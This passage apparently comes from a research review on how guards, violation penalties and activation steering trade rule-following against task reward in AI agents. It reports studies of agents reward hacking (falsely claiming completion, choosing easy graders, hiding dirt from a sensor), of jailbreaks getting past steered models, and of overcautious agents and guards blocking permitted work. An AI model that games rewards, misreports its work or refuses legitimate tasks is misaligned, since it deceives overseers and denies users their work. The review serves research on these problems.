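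Rules that are harmless separately can become restrictive together. MetaAct's guards blocked 35% of actions under each task type's own rules, 45% under large sets of up to about 33 compatible rules, and 51% under sets whose rules overlapped in scope. With overlapping rules, the guards blocked more than half of the actions in 37% of episodes. Zhao and colleagues didn't report scores for this stress test, but an agent has fewer chances to finish when half the actions it proposes are blocked.

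Blocking can also increase token use. Checking an action needs no language model, but the agent has to reason again after each blocked action. MetaAct, the guarded agent, used 85,000 tokens per ScienceWorld episode, against 44,000 for ReAct, a standard agent that reasons before each action. With hand-written guards, the figure was 140,000. But in WebShop, MetaAct used fewer tokens than ReAct (19,000 against 33,000). Token use doesn't affect the score directly, but under a fixed token budget, a guard that causes many retries could leave tasks unfinished.

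Two other guard systems did badly in Zhao and colleagues' main table. AgentSpec enforces rules, written here by a language model, that specify a trigger, a condition and a response. OntoGuard extracts an ontology, a formal description of objects and their relations, from demonstrations and checks actions against it. "Act-only" is a simple agent with no guard, and TextCraft is a text environment about crafting items.

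| Agent | ALFWorld success | ScienceWorld score | TextCraft success | WebShop score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act-only | 79.9% | 44.3 | 61.7% | 57.6 |
| ReAct | 85.1% | 27.5 | 66.7% | 21.7 |
| AgentSpec | 33.6% | 37.4 | 23.3% | 0.0 |
| OntoGuard | 29.9% | 34.1 | 78.3% | 9.3 |
| MetaAct | 95.5% | 62.1 | 95.0% | 62.1 |

AgentSpec appears to reduce reward far less in its own paper than in the competitor's table. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) tested the method on a simulated household robot. Without it, the robot carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in a category. With hand-written rules, it carried out none in any of the ten categories, and its completion of safe tasks fell by about 4 percentage points, from 58.6% to 54.3%. The competitor's table shows drops of 40 points or more in ALFWorld and TextCraft.

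The difference may lie mostly in the rules. When Wang, Poskitt and Sun had a language model write the rules, one meant to prevent spills banned pouring, so the robot could no longer water a houseplant. AgentSpec can also respond to a violation by stopping the agent, and the task then fails even if the action should have been allowed. In TextCraft, Zhao and colleagues' version used only 5,400 tokens per episode, compared with 31,900 for the simple agent, which suggests many episodes ended early. A single bad rule, such as one that blocks the final purchase, would be enough to explain the result of zero in WebShop.

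Zhao and colleagues ran both systems themselves, with the same prompt, model and step limit as their own system. They had less reason to tune a rival's rules than their own, and they didn't give either rival MetaAct's replay test. The table is good evidence that badly fitted guards can ruin an agent's performance, but weak evidence about how either system performs with carefully written rules. The same caution applies to OntoGuard, which beat both unguarded agents in TextCraft and lost to both in ALFWorld.

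### Guards on tool-using agents

Recent studies of agents that call software tools have variously found that guards raise task success, leave it unchanged or lower it. The gains tend to appear where breaking a rule already counts as failing the task. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested an airline's customer-service agent whose tools did not block forbidden changes. The benchmark compares the final database with the correct one, so a forbidden cancellation makes the agent fail. Four guards raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0% (95% interval for the gain 4.0 to 21.2 points), and a repeat with new seeds gave almost the same gain. One guard, which was right all 161 times it fired, produced nearly all of the improvement, while another was right only 5% of the time. The guards added little in a retail test, where the tools themselves enforced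 the rules.

Zhang, Kweon and Han also saw the 235-billion-parameter model improve on the airline tasks, from 39% to 54%. A smaller model that rarely broke the policy did not improve. On another benchmark, where the agent has to recognise from free text when a task is due, the smaller model did worse with the guard's decisions enforced than with no guard. Enforcement makes the agent follow the guard's decision even when that decision is wrong.

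Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026), in *RAIL Guard*, report the clearest case of fewer violations without lower task completion. Their guard reviews tool calls and prompts the agent to revise its plan. Across 1,600 runs per condition, unsafe calls fell from 10.6% to 7.1% (p = 0.007), while task completion went from 70.2% to 71.3%. But they work for the company that makes the guard, and a figure caption in the paper gives completion as 34–38%. The guard also left two thirds of the unsafe calls in place, and a guard that intervenes less has fewer chances to interfere with legitimate work.

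Stricter guards have reduced task performance more. *SkillGuard* (2026) blocks everything that an agent's add-on hasn't declared in advance, and success on harmless tasks fell from 87.1% to 80.6% over 124 runs. One agent accounted for the drop, and two others were unaffected. *AgentGuard* (2026) gave a coding agent 15 learned guardrails. Reviewers counted 129 cases in which the guardrails prevented abnormal behaviour, 100 of them without loss of legitimate work. However, 55 runs lost some legitimate work. The agent often gave up after a block when it could have continued safely.

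The same guard can reduce one model's task performance but not another's. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to predict the consequences of each action and blocked actions that looked risky. In office-style tasks, this raised GLM-5.3-Flash's safety score from 64.4 to 74.5 but cut its completion score from 85.7 to 77.3. Gemini-3.7-Flash's safety score rose less, from 69.5 to 72.2, and its completion score did not fall. Average token use rose more than sixfold. In household tasks, the same method lowered GLM's rate of confirmed safe success from 28.3% to 21.2%.

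Task performance also depends on what happens after a block. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) found that guards that mainly block often reduced success on the user's legitimate task while stopping attacks. A guard that gave the agent feedback on how to revise its plan had the highest task success in every setting of the paper's main attack benchmark, and few attacks succeeded.

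A model's own caution can block permitted actions, as an overcautious guard would. Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) built matched tasks in *AgentBoundary* that differ in how risky they look and whether the agent has permission. With no external guard, GPT-5.5 was safe on 99.5% of the forbidden tasks that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of the permitted tasks that looked risky. The researchers also added a module that revises the agent's reasoning before each action, using what the agent has learned so far about its permissions. Across ten systems, completion of the risky-looking permitted tasks rose by an average of 18.2 percentage points, and safety on the routine-looking forbidden tasks rose by 5.4 points.

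## Training with a penalty for violations

Training can make an agent less likely to propose a forbidden action, whereas a guard has to stop the action every time the agent proposes it. The usual method is to lower the reward whenever the agent breaks a rule, as Hendrycks and colleagues did in one of their Jiminy Cricket experiments. How much task reward the agent loses depends on the size of the penalty and on what else the agent is learning from.

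### A fixed penalty

With a fixed penalty, the agent learns from

training reward = task reward − λ × number of violations

where λ is the steering strength, chosen before training. Suppose an agent can spend an episode in three ways. The last three columns give its average training reward for three values of λ:

| | Task reward | Violations | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden shortcut | 0.9 | 1 | 0.70 | −0.10 | −3.10 |
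| Careful route | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The careful route is best for any λ between 0.375 and 3. Below that range, for example at 0.2, breaking the rule is best. Above it, for example at 4, doing nothing is best, because the agent on the careful route breaks the rule by accident in one episode out of five. Without the accidents there would be no upper limit, since the careful route would always earn 0.6.

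An agent early in training is in a worse position. Suppose its careful route earns only 0.1 and leads to 0.5 violations. That route beats the shortcut only if λ is above 1.6, and beats doing nothing only if λ is below 0.2. No penalty satisfies both conditions, so the agent needs something else, such as demonstrations, to get it to practise the careful route. Yang and colleagues warn that large penalties can destabilise training and produce an agent that does not move.

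Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, gives a simple case where the penalty's size is easy to check. A simulated robot can carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug. It gets a reward of 1 whenever a sensor stops detecting a piece of dirt, so hiding dirt gives the same reward as picking it up. Trained on that reward alone, the robot hid two pieces and delivered none. A penalty of 2 for each hidden piece makes hiding it a net loss of 1. With this penalty, the robot hid nothing and delivered two of the four pieces, which raised the true reward from 0 to 2.

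This result comes from only one test episode per robot, in a single layout. The penalised robot also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500 and learned from 20 demonstrations, so the penalty may not be the only reason it did better. The penalised robot still committed one violation, by picking up a piece of dirt that it never delivered.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

Instead of guessing λ, an experimenter can set the limit d from the constrained decision problem and let training find the penalty. λ is then called a Lagrange multiplier. After each round of training,

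λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

where C is the average number of violations per episode in that round and η is a small step size. The penalty rises while violations exceed the limit, falls when they are below it, and never becomes negative.

In the example above, let d be 0.2, η be 0.1 and λ start at 0. The experienced agent takes the shortcut, so C is 1 and λ rises by 0.08 per round. After five rounds λ is 0.40, and the careful route becomes the best choice. Violations are then exactly at the limit, so λ stops rising.

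If d is 0.1, even the careful route breaks the limit. λ keeps rising until it reaches 3, where doing nothing is as good as taking the careful route. The agent's best option within this limit is to take the careful route in half of its episodes and idle in the rest, which earns 0.3. Tightening the limit from 0.2 to 0.1 therefore halves the reward. Loosening it from 0.2 to 0.3 would let the agent take the shortcut in one episode out of eight, raising the reward by less than 0.04.

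In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) found the same asymmetry in simulated robots. They trained a Lagrangian agent with limits of 15, 25 and 35 on the total violation cost of an episode. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than loosening it from 25 to 35 increased it.

They also compared the Lagrangian method with a fixed penalty on eight robot-control tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. On the easiest level, both methods kept the finished agent within the limit in seven of the eight tasks. On the hardest, the fixed penalty did so in two and the Lagrangian method in all eight. The Lagrangian multiplier can adjust when a harder level adds hazards, unlike a fixed penalty. But the Lagrangian method's safety reduced its reward, and among the agents that stayed within the limit, the Lagrangian one earned the most in only 2 of the 24 combinations of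 task and level.

### Violations before the agent has learned

A finished agent can obey a rule that it broke thousands of times in training. Tomilin and colleagues measured this with the average excess over the limit during training, as a share of the limit:

cumulative violation = average over training of max(C − d, 0) / d

In one task, a humanoid robot has to move forward without exceeding a speed limit. Tomilin and colleagues tracked four constrained methods, all of which produced a finished agent within the limit on violations, but three exceeded that limit during training. P3O, which raises its penalty step by step, was the worst, with an average excess larger than the limit itself. It also learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of the eight tasks, so a table of final results would omit both its main advantage and its main drawback.

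The standard Lagrangian update reacts only after violations occur, and λ can overshoot. A variant that also accounts for how quickly violations are changing had fewer violations during training on every task where either version had any. The two versions were much more similar by the end of training.

In TextWorld or ScienceWorld, a violation during training harms nobody, so usually only the finished agent's violation rate matters. If an agent learns by phoning real people, every violation during training affects someone, so experimenters should report the violation rate during training as well as the finished agent's.

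### When every attempt gets the same reward

In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) present a method for training language-model agents with penalties. Motivated by phone agents, they want an agent to respect business hours or complete a bank's identity check, even when it could finish the task without doing so.

Many language-model agents now learn by group-relative training. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt gets an advantage:

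advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Some versions leave out the division. Training then makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

If every attempt fails, every reward is 0 and so is the average. All the advantages are zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. The same thing happens when every attempt succeeds, even if the agent broke a rule each time. A penalty can separate such attempts. Here is a group of four failures, with λ = 1 and no division by the standard deviation:

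| Attempt | Task reward | Violations | Advantage from task reward | Advantage from penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty helps only if the attempts differ. If all four had broken the rule once, the last column would be zero too.

In RLVP, a rule engine checks each action against the state just before it. If the action breaks a rule, the engine penalizes the words of that action, so that training discourages it and not the whole attempt. The engine also gives credit when the agent does something a rule requires, such as reading a file before overwriting it.

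RLVP normalises the task reward and the rule signals separately before adding them, to keep them balanced. A plain sum would also break the tie in the table, but one signal could dominate the other. If the penalties in a group ranged from 0 to −20 and the task reward were only 0 or 1, the sum would reflect almost only the penalties. Rare, small penalties would have little effect on the sum.

### What RLVP did to violations and success

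Li and Shi first tested the method on their own system-administration and customer-service tasks. Agents had to check a precondition before acting, read something before changing it, and avoid repeating a request that had just been refused. Agents trained on the task reward alone solved the tasks but broke rules in nearly every episode. With the full method, violations fell to near zero and success stayed high for models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

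They chose rules that do not decide whether the task succeeds, so the experiment shows only that the training itself need not damage performance.

They then used TerminalBench, a benchmark in which the agent types real shell commands, and penalised destructive ones such as deleting a directory tree. The figures are averages over five seeds, with standard deviations:

| | Task reward only | With penalty |
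|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 3.71 ± 0.52 | 0.66 ± 0.63 |
| Success rate | 0.122 ± 0.076 | 0.097 ± 0.060 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |

The fall in violations is large and consistent. The penalised agent also did more useful work, so it didn't avoid violations just by being inactive. Li and Shi describe the success rates as statistically equal, but the penalised agent's was a fifth lower, and results varied too much across the five seeds to rule out a real loss. The four-billion-parameter model also rarely solved these tasks to begin with, so its success rate had little room to fall.

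The loss was clearer in Li and Shi's airline customer-service experiment. Over 20 rounds of training, the average reward rose from 0.09 to 0.50 for the agent that learned from the task reward alone, but only from 0.10 to 0.35 for an agent that also learned from rules such as never changing a basic-economy booking. The benchmark already counts following these rules as part of success. Li and Shi argue that the hard part was working out which permitted change the customer wanted, which the rules don't help with.

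All of these are command-line or customer-service tasks. Li and Shi did not test RLVP in TextWorld or ScienceWorld.

### The inaction trap

When an agent learns from a penalty alone, its best policy is to do nothing, which Li and Shi call the inaction trap. They demonstrated it with a 30-billion-parameter model that writes mathematical proofs. They penalized the model for every invalid step and gave it no reward for finishing a proof, and its success fell to zero on all three seeds. When they also rewarded progress, two seeds still collapsed and the third reached perfect success.

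They draw four design rules from these and other experiments:

1. Penalise specific actions that a program can check, never a lack of progress. The easiest way to avoid a penalty for unproductive steps is to take no steps.
2. Keep the task reward as the agent's main reason to act, and use the penalty only to shape how it acts.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the action that obeys the rule. Without the credits, learning was slower and less stable.
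4. Make sure the agent sometimes tries the obedient action during training, and that it can't earn the credit by a trick. A few scripted demonstrations are enough to get it started.

The best evidence for using demonstrations comes from a task in which the agent had to read an access file and request permission before writing to a protected file. If it skipped either step, the write failed without an error message. No agent that learned from rewards alone discovered this procedure, because none tried reading the access file. A single demonstration raised the success rate to 100%. As with the beginner in the first example, no value of λ makes the careful route attractive until the agent has learned to follow it.

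Penalties can make an agent avoid acting even when the rules sound harmless. On the airline tasks, with generic rules such as "confirm before calling", the agent learned to avoid risky calls altogether, and its reward collapsed within a few rounds.

Another way to avoid the trap is to multiply the task reward instead of subtracting from it. *Beyond Task Completion* (Kang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to operate a desktop computer, and gives them the task reward if they triggered no hazard and zero otherwise. Idling then earns nothing. The drawback is that every failed attempt also scores zero, with or without a violation, so the agent again learns nothing from a group of failures.

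Kang and colleagues taught safety mainly through examples, and the choice of examples affected task success. They first trained the agent on a mix of ordinary tasks, refusals, and cases in which the agent avoids a hazard and then finishes the job. It completed 49.7% of ordinary tasks and avoided 66.3% of attacks. When they replaced the hazard-avoiding examples with more refusals, it avoided about as many attacks (66.7%) but completed only 43.2% of tasks. Examples of refusing seem to reduce task success more than examples of finishing safely.

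### Rules stated in words

A rule engine needs a programmer to write every rule. Yang and colleagues wanted agents that could follow a rule written as an ordinary sentence, and built HazardWorld to test this. The rules are in English, but the worlds are a grid and a robot simulation, so these are not text environments. There are three types of rule:

- Budgetary rules limit how often the agent may enter a kind of terrain.
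- Relational rules set a minimum distance, such as staying more than two steps from water.
- Sequential rules depend on what has already happened, such as not walking on water after walking on grass.

HazardWorld separates learning to understand rules from learning a task. In the grid version, the agent trains on 787 written rules and collects a ball, a box and a key worth 1, 2 and 3 points. In the evaluation, the rules are worded in 197 new sentences, and the key is worth −3. The agent can practise the new task, but it no longer receives any signal when it breaks a rule, so it has to work out from the sentence which squares are forbidden. The underlying rules are the same as in training, so the evaluation tests new wordings more than new rules.

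Yang and colleagues still needed true violation labels to train the part of the agent that reads the rule. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, removed that requirement. One language model shortens the rule, and another converts the rule and a description of the current situation into vectors. If the vectors are similar enough, the system counts a violation, and a Lagrangian penalty discourages violations during training. In one grid layout, the system detected 98% of violations, and 90% of those it flagged were real.

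In that layout, the agent with predicted violations and the one with true labels both earned more reward than an unconstrained agent. Lou and colleagues explain that rewards shrink over time. A shorter episode also leaves fewer chances to break a rule, so the penalty pushed the agents towards faster routes, which earned more reward.

Li and Shi got much worse results using a language model as the judge. About 94% of the violations it flagged were real, but agents trained on its penalties never completed the task. In their setting, every attempt failed and agents got no credit for obeying, whereas Lou and colleagues' agents could earn reward from the start. The judge's accuracy may therefore matter less than whether the agent can learn from something besides penalties.

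### A rule learned from demonstrations

Chua and colleagues had the agent infer the rule itself. In their five-by-five grid, the agent reads only sentences such as "You are in room (2, 1)". It uses good demonstrations, which reach the goal safely, and bad ones, which enter the danger zone, to estimate the probability that each move leads into danger. Training subtracts half of that probability from the reward.

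Partway through training, a second danger zone appears and the agent gets new demonstrations that reflect it. The table gives averages over ten trials, before and after the change. "Table" agents store a separate value for every move in every room, and DistilBERT is a small language model:

| Agent | Penalty | Safe success, before → after | Violations per episode, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
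| Table | None | 16% → 19% | 1.76 → 2.59 |
| Table | Learned | 21% → 23% | 0.83 → 1.52 |
| Table | Hand-written | 21% → 21% | 1.10 → 1.86 |
| DistilBERT | None | 30% → 29% | 1.34 → 2.18 |
| DistilBERT | Learned | 20% → 20% | 0 → 0 |
| DistilBERT | Hand-written | 90% → 90% | 0.08 → 0.04 |

For the table agents, the learned penalty cut violations by 53% before the change and 41% after it. Their safe success was about four percentage points higher than without a penalty, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The new demonstrations helped the agent adapt but didn't bring violations back to their earlier level.

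Chua and colleagues report only safe success, not how often the unpenalised agents reached the goal, whether safely or unsafely, so the table can't show how much the penalty reduced reward.

A perfect agent could obey the rule without losing any reward. The path along the edge of the grid avoids both danger zones and takes eight moves, the fewest possible. The low success rates therefore come from poor learning, not from the rule. With the same hand-written penalty, the table agent succeeded safely in 21% of episodes and DistilBERT in 90%.

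## Changing the model's internal activations

Activation steering changes the numbers a language model computes while it runs, without retraining the model or blocking its commands. It can change how agents behave, but few researchers have measured violations and task performance together. Nobody appears to have done so in TextWorld or ScienceWorld.

### Adding a vector

For every token it reads or writes, each layer of a model produces a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called an activation. Activations reflect the text so far and, to some extent, what the model is about to do. To build a steering vector, the experimenter collects activations from moments when the agent obeyed a rule and moments when it broke the rule, averages each set and subtracts:

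v = average when obeying − average when breaking the rule

While the agent plays, a program then replaces the activation h at a chosen layer with

h + α·v

where α is the steering strength. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for obeying and (1, 2) for breaking the rule. Then v is (2, −1). With α = 0.5, an activation of (1, 2) becomes (2, 1.5), which is halfway to the obedient average.

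Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024), in *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*, tried a similar method on an agent that repeatedly chose between two buttons with random payouts and tended to settle on one too early. They built a vector from moments when the agent was undecided and added it at every token the agent wrote, which made the agent explore more. Shuffling the numbers within the vector removed this effect, so the vector's direction mattered, not just its size.

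### What a constant push can damage

When Rahn and colleagues changed the model's activations too strongly, the agent's replies no longer contained a valid action. Even a small rise in such errors matters in a long episode. If the chance of an invalid reply rises from 0.5% to 2% per step, the share of 30-step episodes without one falls from 86% to 55%.

Steering can also harm planning. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik argue in *Don't Lose Focus* that steering vectors shift a model's attention from important tokens to less informative ones. A ScienceWorld agent might then overlook the line that gave the thermometer's location. A vector built from cautious behaviour could also make the agent give up sooner if the examples of caution often included giving up.

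The damage can build up over an episode. Models store the results of processing earlier tokens and reuse them. *Improving Activation Steering*, a project page about multi-turn dialogue, describes how steering alters these stored results, so the model's text becomes less coherent from turn to turn.

Steering does not always cause these problems. In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026), a single vector moved the share of questions on which a small model called a tool from near zero to between 79% and 100%, and the calls stayed well formed. When the model could run live searches, steering also improved the trade-off between the number of searches and accuracy. But answering a question usually takes far fewer steps than a ScienceWorld task.

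### The same strength in chat and in an agent

Experimenters usually choose the steering strength α in single-turn chat. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, tested whether the same α has the same effect in an agent that reasons, calls tools and reads the results. The steering vectors made models either more or less likely to refuse requests. Pinto varied α in both settings for six models, which gave eight pairs of dose-response curves.

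An earlier study by Pinto had summarised each model with one ratio, the effect in the agent divided by the effect in chat. An invented example shows why that can mislead:

| Strength | Refusals in chat | Refusals in the agent | Ratio of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% | – |
| 5 | 10% | 40% | 3.0 |
| 10 | 50% | 85% | 1.5 |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 0.9 |

At a strength of 5, steering adds 30 points in the agent and 10 in chat, so the vector seems three times as powerful in the agent. But at a strength of 20, it adds 90 points in the agent and 100 in chat, so it seems weaker in the agent.

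Pinto found such reversals in all five pairs of curves that qualified for this test. As a replacement for the ratio, Pinto uses the shift in the half-effect dose, the strength at which a fitted curve is halfway between its two ends. In the example, this is 10 in chat and about 6.7 in the agent. These are the real results:

| Model and vector | Ratio, low dose → high dose | Half-effect dose in chat | Half-effect dose in the agent |
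|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, more refusals | 0.07 → 1.11 | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B, fewer refusals | 3.88 → 0.59 | 17.9 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fewer refusals | 2.61 → 0.87 | 17.0 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, more refusals | 10.05 → 0.84 | 33.0 | 20.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, more refusals | 2.01 → 0.91 | 17.8 | 17.5 |

In a sixth usable pair, for Gemma-3-12B, the half-effect dose in the agent was 62% of the dose in chat. Llama was the only model that clearly needed a higher dose as an agent (95% interval for the shift 0.8 to 1.3). That result is fragile, because the interval included zero when Pinto left out the highest doses, where the steering vector no longer stood out from random ones. Pinto had predicted that Gemma would need a higher dose as an agent, but it needed a lower one. For now, testing several strengths on the agent itself seems to be the only reliable way to find the right one.

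Testing a single steering strength therefore can't show how much reward an agent loses by obeying. An experimenter who measured the half-effect dose for suppressing refusals in chat and used it on the Qwen2.5-7B agent would steer nearly three times as strongly as intended, and any fall in reward could come from the excess. With Llama, the steering would be too weak, and a small loss of reward might only mean that it had little effect.

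Very strong steering can also produce misleading compliance figures. At a strength of 30, a vector for inducing refusals had almost its full effect on the OLMo agent's coherent replies, but only 23% of its replies were coherent, and at 43 only about 1% were. Pinto excluded this pair of curves from the main conclusions. The study measured refusals and coherence, not task reward, so it shows how to choose strengths but not how much steering reduces reward.

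### Agents that could cheat

In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) created a "gameable" version of ALFWorld, in which the agent can cheat by choosing an easy grader or claiming that it has finished the task. They fine-tuned models on varying mixtures of harmless examples and examples of reward hacking, which means earning a measured reward without doing the intended task.

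Researchers monitored how strongly an agent's activations resembled reward hacking as it reasoned, and how uncertain it was about the next token. The hacking signal alone was a poor predictor of behaviour. A Qwen model trained only on hacking examples had the highest average hacking signal, 0.97, but cheated in 2% of steps. A model trained on an even mixture of hacking and other examples averaged 0.89 and cheated in 45% of steps.

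Wilhelm and Kao then subtracted a reward-hacking vector at every token. In the selected results they report, the proxy score that the evenly mixed model earned without completing the task fell by 2.2, and choices of the easy grader and false claims of completion also fell. They planned to compare task success, but their table of steering results omits both task success and the unsteered totals. The experiment therefore shows that steering can reduce cheating, but not whether the agents kept their task reward. In WebShop, they monitored agents for bad purchases but didn't steer them.

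*Steering Away From Shortcuts*, a thesis from UC San Diego, does report both measures, for a coding agent on 103 tasks. It subtracts a "cheating" vector either only while the model reads the prompt or also while it writes:

| Steering | Tasks solved by cheating | Tasks solved legitimately |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 23.3% |
| While reading | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| While reading and writing | 1.0% | 13.5% |

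Steering while reading cut cheating by 51% and legitimate solutions by 46%, about the same effect as not running the agent on half of the tasks. Steering throughout worked much better, cutting cheating by 87% and legitimate solutions by 42%, but it still lost about ten legitimate solutions to prevent about seven cheats.

An older experiment on text games found a much smaller loss. *Representation Engineering* (2023) trained a model to shift its own activations away from immorality and power-seeking, then tested it on 30 MACHIAVELLI games. Both behaviours fell, but average reward stayed on par with the baseline. This is encouraging, but if the agent was as weak as the LLaMA 2 agent that Mujtaba and colleagues tested, it had little reward to lose.

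The method for choosing α can also build in a loss. *Agent MechSuits* (2026), which steers command-line agents, has a language model rate the output for safety and usefulness from 0 to 10 and look for the α that maximises

0.6 × safety + 0.4 × usefulness

An output rated 10 for safety and 5 for usefulness gets 8.0, while one rated 7 and 9 gets 7.8. The tuner would choose the first, though it is much less useful. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) suggests a safer procedure for ordinary text generation. The experimenter first finds the strength at which output starts to break down, then picks the most effective lower strength that keeps the loss of quality within a fixed limit.

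### Steering only when needed

Conditional steering pushes only when the model seems about to do something unwanted. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, train a small classifier for each layer they steer. It reads the activation h and outputs a number g(h) between 0 and 1, which is higher when the activation resembles those from unwanted text. For a simple added vector, their method (DSAS) replaces h with

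h + g(h)·α·v

With α = 2, a harmless token with g = 0.05 gets a push of 0.1v, and a suspicious one with g = 0.9 gets 1.8v.

Steering a model unconditionally can disrupt its writing on unrelated topics. In one demonstration, they steered a model away from bananas and asked it to continue a story about an old man in a forest. When the steering was always on, the model wrote about creating an instance of a "User" class in a program. When the classifier controlled the steering, the model continued the story.

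In their main experiment, the unwanted behaviour was toxic language. For each method they chose the strength that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) by more than 5% or lowering accuracy on a general-knowledge test, MMLU, by more than 3%. The table shows the results for a simple added vector:

| Model | Toxicity, no steering | Toxicity, constant push | Toxicity, conditional push | MMLU, none / constant / conditional |
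|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) | 25.5% | 13.7% | 8.6% | 60.8 / 60.0 / 59.8 |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 18.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% | 53.1 / 51.8 / 51.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 29.4% | 14.2% | 9.8% | 74.2 / 73.1 / 73.0 |

The conditional push removed more toxicity for about the same loss of accuracy. But on the largest model, an older conditional method called CAST, which switches the push fully on or off, reached 11.1%, better than four of the five versions of DSAS.

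These figures come from single-turn text, and agents may be harder to steer this way. If an agent has two chances to break a rule in 30 steps, the classifier has to recognise both in time and leave the other 28 steps alone. When Wilhelm and Kao flagged the 20% of steps with the highest predicted risk, using activations alone, they caught 68% of the cheating that followed but only 20% of bad actions in general, no better than chance. They also tried steering only when a risk score was high, but this didn't work consistently.

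### Side effects that ordinary checks miss

A steered model can pass the usual tests and still become less safe. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered chat models to stop refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to make a prop knife for a play. Their training examples also included refusals of harmful requests, so that the models would keep refusing those. They then added jailbreaks, texts designed to get past a model's safeguards, to harmful requests. These are the results for a difference-of-averages vector, before and after steering:

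| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safety on harmful requests | Safety with jailbreaks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen 7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama 3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

Fluency and scores on knowledge and mathematics tests mostly did not drop, so an evaluator who checked only those and ordinary harmful requests would have missed most of the damage. Goyal and Daumé found that a jailbreak moves the activations of a harmful request towards those of harmless ones. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests therefore also makes it more willing to answer disguised harmful ones.

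These results also come from single-turn text and models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the vector encouraged the models to comply with requests rather than obey a rule. Still, evaluators should test whether an agent steered to obey one rule starts breaking another, and whether it obeys only when the situation resembles the examples used to create the vector.

### The missing experiment

The closest study in ScienceWorld, *From Actions to Understanding* (2026), steered the agent towards success rather than obedience. Kaur, Padhi and colleagues built a vector from successful and failing steps and applied it once per episode, at the third step, with a strength of 0.025. Accuracy rose by 1.1%, compared with 6.8% for a more resource-intensive training method. In one example, the steered agent focused on the thermometer before the unknown substance, as instructed, while the unsteered agent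 got the order wrong. But Kaur and colleagues didn't count such violations across episodes.

An experimenter could fill the gap with the focus rules and 60 test episodes that Zhao and colleagues used. One of their models, Qwen3-8B, has public weights, which activation steering requires. The steering vector should come from separate training tasks. Because activations drift during an episode, the experimenter should first subtract each episode's average. Rahn and colleagues found this step essential.

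| Condition | Number of settings |
|---|---|
| No steering | 1 |
| Rule in the prompt | 1 |
| Obedience vector at five strengths | 5 |
| Five random vectors of the same length, each at the same five strengths | 25 |

The strengths should span at least a fourfold range and include values on both sides of the agent's half-effect dose, as Pinto required. The prompt condition matters because activation steering often does worse than prompting, according to *Steer Like the LLM*. The experiment should record each episode's violation count, score, length and number of rejected commands. The 32 settings would take 1,920 episodes, or about 84 million tokens if each episode used as many as Zhao and colleagues' ReAct agent.

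The random vectors would help separate the effect of obeying the rule from the effect of disturbing the activations. Suppose the obedience vector cuts the episode-level violation rate from 70% to 20% and lowers the score by 6 points, while random vectors of the same strength cut the violation rate only to 65% but lower the score by 5 points. Most of the lost reward would then probably come from the disturbance. If the random vectors also cut the violation rate to 20%, the obedience vector would be no better than a random one at reducing violations.

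Obeying the focus rules tends to raise the score, so the experimenter should also repeat the test with a ban on using the stove in melting and boiling tasks.

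## Confidence intervals for reward and violations

In many published experiments, the measured drop in reward is only a few points, and chance alone can produce differences of that size. A confidence interval gives a range of plausible true values. If researchers repeated an experiment many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value.

Papers on agents often omit confidence intervals. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, collected 171 results on agents that improve their own prompts, memories or tools. The new methods beat their strongest competitors by a median of 3.4 percentage points, but none of the results included an estimate of variance. *FlyAOC* (2026) names five influential agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench and WebArena, whose papers reported scores without formal intervals.

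### What the experiment repeats

An agent's average score depends on which tasks it gets and how its random choices turn out on each attempt. If the agent learns, the score also depends on the training run. A confidence interval covers only the kinds of variation that the experimenter sampled.

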